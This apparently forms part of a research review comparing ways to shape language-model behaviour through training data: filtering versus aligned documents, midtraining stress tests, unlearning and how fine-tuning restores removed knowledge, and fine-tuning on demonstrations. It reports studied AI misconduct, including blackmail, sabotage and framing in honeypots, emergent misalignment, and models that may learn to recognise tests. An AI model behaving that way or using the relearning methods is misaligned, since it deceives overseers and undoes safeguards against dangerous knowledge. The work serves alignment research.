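Before post-training, filtering and aligned documents both reduced misaligned choices. The documents reduced them far more but did not make filtering redundant. On the article questions, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points without the documents and by 5 with them. Odds are arguably the better scale, however, because training acts on logits. Filtering divided the odds of a misaligned answer by 1.8 without the documents and by 2.3 with them. On the textbook questions, it divided the odds by 2.4 without the documents and by 1.5 with them.

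Post-training made filtering nearly redundant. Among models trained on aligned documents, the filtered one ended with slightly more misalignment than the unfiltered one, at 16 percent against 13. With a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it had slightly less, at 7 percent against 9. Filtering alone was 14 points better than no intervention before post-training but only 4 points better afterwards, while aligned documents alone were still 22 points better. The unfiltered model trained on aligned documents got slightly worse during post-training, rising from 9 to 13 percent. Tice and colleagues attribute this to post-training data that covered misuse by people but hardly covered deception or power-seeking by an AI.

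The effect lasted through training on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, which left each model's rate of misaligned choices roughly unchanged. But it did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four main models misbehaved in this way, including the one trained on aligned documents.

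Filtering alone lowered average capability across the seven benchmarks by 1 point, adding aligned documents at the end lowered it by 2, and adding them throughout lowered it by 4. The 4-point drop was mostly in two reasoning tests, ARC Easy (from 85 to 74 percent) and PIQA (from 66 to 55 percent). Adding misaligned documents throughout lowered the average by a similar amount, 3 points, so the drop probably came from the kind of text and had little to do with its moral content.

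### How close the documents were to the test

The comparison between 9 and 31 percent favors adding, but the added documents were targeted more precisely than the blocklist. They covered the exact scenarios in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents per question. Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist, which targeted no particular scenario, to catch all 230 of their labeled examples of conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, and they accepted many false positives. Its terms included "large language models" and the names of AI companies, and it flagged a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics. It also removed favorable and neutral writing about AI. The experiment therefore compares training on thousands of worked answers with training on almost no discussion of AI, so the two conditions differ greatly in the information provided as well as in method.

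Aligned documents reduced misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40 to 6 percent. This partly answers the objection, since it shows that the model hadn't simply memorized answers to particular questions. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same risks, so the textbook set tests unfamiliar questions on a familiar subject.

A side experiment better shows what addition achieves when it isn't aimed at the test. Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of classic fiction, rewritten to include good AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. In a separate run, they added about 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. Both did much worse than the targeted documents, although all the models in this experiment used filtered data. Tice and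 colleagues suggest that most of the words in stories go to plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to generalize from kindness in everyday settings to restraint in dangerous ones. They also acknowledge that the targeted documents may have done better mainly because they were closer to the test. If so, the gap between untargeted addition and untargeted removal would probably be much smaller than 9 against 31.

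The opposite test would use a filter as precise as the documents, removing only texts in which an AI engages in the behavior the questions test. Even that filter might miss some of what causes misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic records of AI agents at work. Models trained on the records remained more misaligned even after the researchers removed the harmful actions, whereas records generated to be benign from the start reduced misalignment. The researchers conclude that the process that generated the original records had left a disposition in them that no individual action revealed.

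### What a question with two options can't show

A model that ignored the content of the questions would score 50 percent, because Tice and colleagues presented each question with its options in both orders. The unfiltered model scored close to that, at 45 and 40 percent. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, and its pretraining came from an earlier project on filtering dangerous knowledge. Part of its score may therefore reflect weak engagement with the questions rather than having learned to expect AI systems to behave badly. This is less of a problem for the aligned documents result, because 9 percent is far from chance.

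The format also can't reveal whether another bad behavior replaces the suppressed one, which is the main weakness that theory predicts for subtraction. Each question has only two options, one of them aligned, so any probability the misaligned option loses must go to the aligned one. The questions can still measure whether a filter makes the misaligned option less likely to be chosen.

Removing almost all discussion of AI moved the model's answers further from chance and toward the aligned option. This suggests that a model doesn't have to learn about misconduct in order to avoid it; if it did, filtering might have produced random choices or worse. The filtered model may have relied on what ordinary text implies about honesty and cooperation. On a personality questionnaire, however, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as manipulativeness and closer to chance, which Tice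 and colleagues take as a sign that it had not learned well how an AI should behave. The case for filtering therefore depends on which test a developer uses.

### Good documents and bad documents

Tice and colleagues also compared adding aligned documents with adding misaligned ones. The comparison bears on their hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that models learn to misbehave from accounts of AI misbehavior. It doesn't show whether adding works better than removing, since both interventions add text. On the article questions, where the baseline was 45 percent, adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the rate by 36 points, while adding misaligned ones raised it by only 6. On the textbook questions, misaligned documents had no measurable effect.

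Misaligned documents can have a much larger effect than the rise from 45 to 51 percent suggests. At the end of training, a tenth as many raised the rate of misaligned answers to 74 percent on the article questions and 68 percent on the textbook questions. The asymmetry remained because aligned documents also had a stronger effect at the end. They divided the odds of a misaligned answer to an article question by roughly 90, while misaligned documents multiplied the odds by about 3.4.

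The results after post-training are odder. The model with misaligned documents throughout fell to 27 percent, lower than both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the behavior easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have found with toxic text. The model with misaligned documents at the end finished at 46 percent, higher than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for why the model with misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned early in midtraining, when it was still receiving them in the same proportion.

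Early exposure to bad text followed by correction thus worked better than omitting the text, at least on these questions. The post-training included demonstrations of good answers as well as preference pairs, so the result doesn't support suppression alone. It suggests that the amount of bad text doesn't reliably predict a model's eventual conduct unless one also knows when the text appeared and what came after it.

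### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version received 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) between pretraining and the later stages. A second received the same number of misaligned documents, and a third received neither. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but left out safety training so that any differences would come from the documents.

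On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on aligned documents best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The difference between models trained with aligned and misaligned documents mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven sets of chat tests, including one on compliance with its published rules for model behavior and one on deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. The models scored about the same on five of the seven. Those trained with aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while those trained with misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs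 that affect people's well-being.

Both versions with documents did at least as well as the one without on all the chat tests, and much better on the blackmail scenario and the well-being benchmark. So the documents still had some effect, but it hardly depended on whether the AI in them behaved well. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment made possible failures more salient to the model, and that reinforcement learning could then teach good conduct more efficiently. This would fit the idea that a model must represent a behavior to avoid it. But the version without documents received no other text in their place, so the benefit may have come partly from the extra training. OpenAI also says the documents may have taught the models to recognize tests, in which case the higher scores wouldn't mean better conduct elsewhere.

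The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on coding problems that have no honest solution. The three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly. The version with aligned documents scored best on a test of falsifying logs and a test of collusion between AI agents, but worst on a test of checking long documents.

These results are consistent with those of Tice and colleagues, whose strongest evidence comes from questions that closely resemble the documents. OpenAI also found an effect on such questions. But its results weaken the case for using those questions to predict behavior in real use. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that it tried only one kind of document, and that the effects of text added earlier might last longer. It didn't test a model trained on filtered data, so its disappointing results for aligned documents aren't evidence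 that removing data would have worked better.

### When later training contradicts the documents

The closest thing to a later replication is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different task. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Each model was midtrained on one kind of document, given some general instruction training, and then given 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

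The documents largely determined which motive the model followed when the two conflicted. On voyages with such a conflict, Baines and colleagues found that their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90 percent of the time after training on the charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after training on the other documents. This supports a central claim for additive midtraining, that it can influence how a model generalizes from incomplete examples.

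The effect was easy to undo. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones that favored the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model trained on charter documents then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

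Models also had difficulty following rules that fine-tuning didn't cover. In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples favored the charter, but none involved two of its seven clauses. The largest model complied with those two clauses 53 percent of the time with charter documents and 19 percent without them. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the rates were 37 and 26 percent. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

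Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the later training used demonstrations, but by only 8 when it used rewards and the model wrote no reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

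Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple fictional setting. Ordinary pretraining text also gave the charter no support, whereas it gives honesty and restraint a great deal, so real values may be harder to train away. Even so, the 2 percent result is a reason to combine the two approaches. A developer who relies on added documents has more reason to search the later training data for examples that contradict those documents and to remove them, which is a use of omission.

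A midtraining result may not hold at other model sizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found an effect in a model with 120 billion parameters that didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion.

### When and how unwanted material appears

A developer can also keep a dangerous subject in the training data but change how the text treats it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared this with leaving the subject out, in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. They used a language model to rewrite harmful passages, keeping the useful facts and explaining the danger. They turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. One model received this material from the start of pretraining,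 one after 20 percent and one after 60 percent. The last two saw only safe text before then, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests, and the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the least likely. All four then received the same instruction training, which included refusals, and the models that started partway through still did better than the one trained only on safe text. After further training on mathematics, the 20 percent start gave the best protection. All four models averaged between 35.6 and 37.2 percent on capability benchmarks, with no sign that the added material reduced capability.

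The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model with only safe text hadn't yet been trained on refusals, so it isn't surprising that it continued harmful requests. The advantage after instruction training is more informative, because by then all four models had learned to refuse. Starting earlier also means more rewritten text in total, but Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so timing probably has a separate effect.

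The best time also depended on how the developer used the model. Sam and colleagues tried a search procedure that considers several continuations at once and drops those that seem to be leading toward harmful text. The procedure relied on a warning label they had inserted into harmful passages during pretraining, and worked best when the model had seen the label from the start. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, the model could use bad text that came with a marker.

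This evidence against omission and the evidence for it concern different kinds of conduct. Sam and colleagues measured whether a model helps a person with a harmful request, while Tice and colleagues measured whether a model chooses a harmful action on its own. A filter could plausibly make a model less likely to choose harmful actions but more likely to help with harmful requests.

Two studies with artificial data look at why the mix and order of pretraining text might affect later training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built tasks with two equally coherent answers and labeled one of them misaligned. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent, trained every model to give the aligned answer, and then fine-tuned each one on misaligned answers for one task in one subject area. On the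 hardest task, the misaligned answer spread to other subject areas about 7 percent of the time with the lowest share and 15 percent with the highest. On the easiest task, it spread 15 to 18 percent of the time at every share tested.

This gives some support to the idea that omitting misaligned examples leaves less for later training to recover, at least for tasks that a model has learned poorly. The support is limited because every model was trained on some misaligned examples, and even the lowest share was nearly a third of the data. The labels were also arbitrary, so the experiment shows how a pattern of answers spreads but can't capture anything specific to harmful content.

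*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model stores two behaviors separately enough for a developer to suppress only one. Bruijns and colleagues trained small two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples that came before it. Some networks were trained on both tasks equally throughout, while others began with 90 percent of one task and moved gradually to an even mix. They then trained the networks to refuse one of the tasks. The networks with equal exposure began refusing the other task too, while those with the uneven start mostly did not.

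The reason was the networks' internal organization. After an uneven start, disabling the second attention layer cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to about 2 percent but left accuracy on copying the last at 99 percent. After equal exposure, disabling it damaged both tasks. A behavior that relies on the same components as a useful one is hard to suppress without damaging the useful one, whatever method the developer uses. On this account, the side effects of suppression depend partly on training choices made long before it begins.

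Bruijns and colleagues got a similar result with an artificial language: models that first saw mostly rule-following sentences followed the rules more reliably later. This fits Sam and colleagues' finding that a period of safe text should come first. It is harder to reconcile with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose models suffered the most lasting damage when misaligned documents came last. The results may differ because the artificial-language curriculum ended with an even mix of good and bad examples, while the final billion tokens for Tice and colleagues' models contained misaligned documents and no aligned ones.

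## Experiments on removing knowledge

Teaching a model to behave well doesn't remove its knowledge. A model trained on good examples to withhold instructions for making a weapon still contains those instructions, and anyone who can change its parameters can train it to provide them. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developers can't recall them. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from EleutherAI, a research group that releases such models, describes the alternative: a model without knowledge of how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses.

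A developer could still try to replace true information with false information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind that post, using biology knowledge as a fairly harmless proxy for bioweapons knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite about 24,000 documents, once with inconspicuous errors and once with radical changes, and mixed the results into the midtraining data. Adding the false documents gave no clear benefit beyond that of filtering out the true ones. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the test of the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess, and that errors invented separately for each document never formed a coherent false belief.

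That leaves three subtractive methods: omitting the material from pretraining, penalizing it during pretraining, and unlearning it once the model is finished.

### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods use two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization both target the model's output, penalizing it for producing the text to forget. Gradient ascent applies this penalty without limit, while negative preference optimization weakens it as the model becomes less likely to produce the text.

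Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the activations instead. The developer picks a layer near the middle of the model and a random direction $u$, then trains the model to minimize

$$L = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the activation at the same token before unlearning, $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\alpha$ is the weight on retaining other abilities. The first term pulls the activations for all the dangerous text toward one meaningless point, so that later layers can't tell one fact from another. The second holds the activations for other text in place. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU does specify a replacement, but the replacement is noise. Circuit breaking, a related method, makes the activations for the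 dangerous text perpendicular to what they used to be.

A model that scores low on a test after unlearning may have stopped expressing the knowledge, may represent it more weakly, or may be equivalent to a model that never saw the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes these three cases. It calls only the last "true forgetting" and concludes that none of the families of methods it reviewed achieves it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a model may still hold recoverable knowledge after unlearning or when it refuses to answer.

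### What returns after further training

Further training can show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. If it was removed, the model should have to learn it again from the beginning. If it comes back quickly, or comes back after training on data that doesn't contain it, most of it was still there.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. On questions about cyberattacks, RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 28.7 percent, close to what guessing would give, and retraining raised it to 54.6 percent. On biology questions, accuracy fell from 64.0 to 26.7 percent, then rose to 49.8 percent after retraining. RMU also lowered the score on a general knowledge exam from 65.1 percent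 to 52.8 percent in the cyberattack experiment and to 45.5 percent in the biology one.

Xiao and colleagues explain the rapid return by the geometry of the activations. Across the text to forget, the activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest. Unlearning mostly moves them along the few high-variance directions, and further training on similar text reverses those changes first. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that $T$ steps of further training undo:

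$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant (not the one in RMU). If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time further training has undone 90 percent of the change along the higher-variance direction, it has undone only about 2 percent along the other.

This suggests confining unlearning to the low-variance directions. That change alone hardly helped RMU, whose accuracy on the cyberattack questions still returned to 53.9 percent. It worked much better when combined with two other techniques, one that disrupts the outputs of particular layers and one that removes high-variance directions from each training update. The combination lowered accuracy to 25.9 percent, and further training raised it only to 31.6 percent, while the general knowledge score stayed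 at 64.7. So RMU's weakness does not apply to every method of changing a finished model.

A second explanation concerns individual neurons. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated each neuron's influence on a fact by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. The neuron supports the answer if the product is positive and works against it if the product is negative. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. With most methods, however, negative influences grew more than positive ones shrank. The neurons that supported the fact kept much of their effect, while others came to inhibit it.

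Yang and colleagues then trained the models on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to the forgotten facts, which were all about celebrities. Accuracy on those facts rose from zero to between 14 and 64 percent, depending on the model and on which of six existing methods had done the unlearning. Yang and colleagues treat 33 percent as chance for these questions, so only the higher figures are clear evidence of recovered facts. Training on a tenth of the forgotten facts was more telling, since it raised accuracy on the others to between 18 and 68 percent. When they added a term to the loss that kept negative influences from growing, accuracy after the same training was only 15 percent in one model and 5 percent in the other.

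Training on harmless data can restore unlearned knowledge even when the data covers a different subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn ten invented authors. Later training on similarly worded questions about other authors restored more of the ten names than training on differently worded questions about the ten themselves. In a separate test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books. The filler contained no information about Harry Potter, so the model must have kept something. However, recovery was measured by word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of it may have been ordinary phrasing. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it made the forgetting more durable.

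These results fit the idea that a penalty hides a mechanism without removing it, at least for penalties on a finished model. They also provide a standard for judging the alternatives. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several of their models on general encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, but models trained without the biology documents showed no increase in knowledge of the subject.

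### Leaving out documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained those 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, or 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of midtraining documents. A less strict version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier, which reduced the share removed at that stage to 4.96 percent. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

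It was hard to test whether the models lacked the knowledge, because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46 percent, and the unfiltered model scored only a little over 50. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made one version of the test without the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and a second in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on the second version. On the first, filtering reduced accuracy, but circuit breaking reduced it further. There was no visible loss of general abilities.

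The large difference was in durability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the methods applied after pretraining withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting good data to be the real obstacle. The collection of biology and other security-related material used in their test cost its makers over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

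In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models on the remainder. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33 percent, and the models kept their useful capabilities. This is a much smaller effect than a drop to chance, although the studies' tests and filters differ too much for a direct comparison.

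### Leaving out tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, but a dangerous passage may take up only one sentence of an otherwise harmless article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology.

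The token filter had two versions. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but gets no training signal from predicting them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. Both versions remove less useful text than a document filter does, and the models stayed better at biology for the same loss of medical ability.

Rathi and Radford's largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

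Document filtering looked less effective when the models were trained further on medical text. At the largest size, the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU did, while the model with medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. RMU had initially damaged medical prediction more than any of the filters, so the size of the initial effect was a poor predictor of how long it would last.

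Filtering also depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a weak classifier can set it to remove far more than it should, and a large enough model will still learn the wanted subjects from what remains, though with some loss of performance on all subjects.

### Penalizing knowledge during pretraining

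Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used filtered-out documents as negative examples. They removed medical documents from educational web text, trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest, and interrupted the training at regular intervals to penalize some of the removed documents.

The filter was deliberately broad. It removed 20 percent of the corpus by tokens, which in a test sample caught 99 percent of medical documents, although fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. After every 50 ordinary steps, training included one penalty step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, at five times the usual learning rate (three times for the largest model). The penalty steps added about 2 percent to the computation.

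Glarou and Jaggi compared the result with document filtering alone, token filtering, and RMU. They applied RMU to the document-filtered model, using as many medical tokens as the penalty had, so its result shows what RMU adds to document filtering. They measured durability by how much training on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, each model needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on everything.

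These are the results for the largest models. The middle columns give the increase in loss on correct answers, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Fine-tuning needed, relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 1.0× |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 2.2× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 1.5× |
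| Document filtering with penalty steps | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 20.4× |

Regaining the lost ability took more than nine times as much training with the penalty as with token filtering. But with the penalty, the loss on correct biology answers also rose by 0.59, which means that each token became about 45 percent less probable on average, compared with 36 percent for document filtering alone. For general questions, the reduction was about 15 percent, compared with 3 percent. In medicine, the tokens of correct answers became about 60 times less probable.

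The penalty worked better in larger models. It multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 3.1 in a model with 113 million parameters, by 4.1 at 224 million and by 13.5 at 521 million, while RMU multiplied it by between 1.3 and 1.5 at all three sizes. The penalty's side effects also improved with size. It did more harm to biology than either token filtering or RMU in the smallest model, but much less than either in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings at the largest size to keep general performance comparable, so the last step of this trend is less certain.

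### How much the factor of 20 means

In absolute terms, undoing any of these defenses took little further training. The largest filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text, and the one with penalties after 2.09 million, about 0.01 percent of its pretraining data. This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from what the two groups measured. Predicting the text of a medical paper depends heavily on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this reading. When their 521-million-parameter model with filtered documents had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed text, its loss on medical questions was still 1.54 higher, no better than before the fine-tuning.

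The penalty's advantage was also smaller on medical questions. When each 521-million-parameter model had caught up on PubMed text, the one with penalties was still 2.32 behind on the questions, almost the same as the one with token filtering (2.34). At the two largest model sizes, longer fine-tuning left the penalty ahead of document filtering but level with token filtering. The figure of 20.4 therefore describes how hard it is to relearn to predict medical text, and may overstate how hard it is to relearn medicine.

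Glarou and Jaggi covered only one subject, used models that are tiny by current standards, and pretrained each model only once. They haven't shown that the trend continues in larger models or applies to dangerous knowledge. They also haven't tried combining penalty steps with token filtering.

### Why the same penalty fails afterwards

Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, with an extra term to keep the model's general predictions stable. In the 521-million-parameter model, this multiplied the fine-tuning needed by about 1.05. Applying the same kind of penalty to the same documents during pretraining multiplied it by 13.5.

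The late penalty can't have failed mainly because it had to cover up existing knowledge, since the ordinary training used filtered data in both cases and left little medical knowledge to cover up. The amount of initial damage isn't a sufficient explanation either. RMU raised the loss on PubMed text by 3.28 at this size, far more than late gradient ascent did, and still gave a factor of only 1.4.

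Ordinary training between the penalty steps seems to let a developer keep applying the penalty without wrecking the model, whereas unlimited gradient ascent on a finished model would wreck it. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training supports useful predictions elsewhere while the penalty opposes the medical ones. The penalty doesn't have to run from the beginning of pretraining. When it started 60 percent of the way through, with the same total number of penalty steps, the factor in the 521-million-parameter model rose to 16.0, but the harm to biology performance rose too.

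The results depend heavily on the details of the procedure. An optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, keeps running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for the penalty. When ordinary training and the penalty shared averages in a small model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and the removal was no more durable. The shared version looked far more effective before fine-tuning, but almost all of the extra loss on medical text vanished within the first few fine-tuning steps.

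They also tested six losses that were less open-ended than gradient ascent. Some trained the model to predict something specific in place of medical text, such as the output of a weaker model, and one stopped lowering a token's probability once it fell below that of a random guess. In the smallest model, gradient ascent gave the best tradeoff between durable removal and general performance. This fits the prediction that specifying a replacement matters less when removing knowledge than when suppressing behavior.

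Adding an active penalty to filtering made medical text harder to relearn than filtering alone did, which contradicts a simple rule that developers should avoid suppression or that leaving data out always beats penalizing it. But the penalty worked best as a supplement to filtering. In the smallest model, it made relearning harder even without a filter, but general performance suffered more. Glarou and Jaggi expect the filter to matter more in larger models, which might have room to learn medicine from the ordinary data despite the penalty.

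### What a model does without the knowledge

Removing knowledge doesn't determine how a model will respond when someone asks for it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered medical questions with confident nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A developer would usually prefer a refusal, which requires adding behavior.

Removing a model's knowledge of a subject could make it worse at refusing questions about that subject, if refusing requires understanding. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model with medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

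They think a token-filtered model can recognize a forbidden subject simply because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Toxic language offers no such clue, since its words also appear in harmless text. They also found a weakness that this explanation predicts. The filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

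O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between tendencies and technical facts. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, and concluded that a model must understand bad behavior to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this holds for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise information. Technical facts come from few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't supply the facts.

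A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and models with both defenses were also the most resistant to several other kinds of attack. None of the defenses held against a combination of further training and supplied text. Filtering limits what a model can recall, but a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned, so it also needs some tendency not to help with harmful requests.

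## Fine-tuning experiments with demonstrations, reasons and character

Developers mostly create such tendencies during fine-tuning, by training a model to imitate examples of good conduct. An example can show only the right action, explain the reasons for it, or express a character from which the action follows. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the type of example often mattered more than the number. But most of these experiments compare different ways of adding desired behavior, so they are only indirect evidence on how adding it compares with penalizing undesired behavior.

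### Examples of restraint

Kutasov and colleagues ran many of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Claude Opus 4, which had resorted to blackmail. They used three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. One was the blackmail scenario, and the other two offered chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. On average, the model took the harmful option 22 percent of the time.

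Training on situations much like those in the tests lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The training data consisted of about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens). The assistant declined the unethical option in all of them, because a language model acting as a judge had discarded the transcripts in which it accepted.

The researchers then generated new answers using an extra system prompt with instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act transparently and oppose deception. They applied the same filter and removed the prompt before training, so that the model would learn to answer this way without it. Training on answers from the best version of the prompt lowered the rate to about 3 percent. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

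The assistant declines in both sets of transcripts, but its explanations differ. In one transcript without the extra prompt, an assistant that inspects boat propellers has a chance to sabotage a competing system. It discusses at length how the competitor threatens its goals, then rules out sabotage in one sentence about integrity. In a transcript with the prompt, an assistant facing an unfair performance comparison lists its obligations, recognizes that changing the data would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels.

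| Training data | Harmful actions in the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

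### Why the first dataset resembles suppression

The demonstrations in the first dataset were the model's own ordinary answers, which the judge selected only for the absence of misconduct. Although training on demonstrations looks like addition, imitating these answers is close to penalizing the ones the judge rejected, by the same argument that makes rewards and penalties equivalent on average in reinforcement learning.

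Suppose the judge keeps a share $a$ of the model's answers. Let $g_{\text{kept}}$ be the average derivative of the log-probability over the answers it keeps, and $g_{\text{cut}}$ the average over those it discards. Averaged over everything a model writes, this derivative is zero, so

$$a\,g_{\text{kept}} + (1-a)\,g_{\text{cut}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_{\text{kept}} = -\frac{1-a}{a}\,g_{\text{cut}}$$

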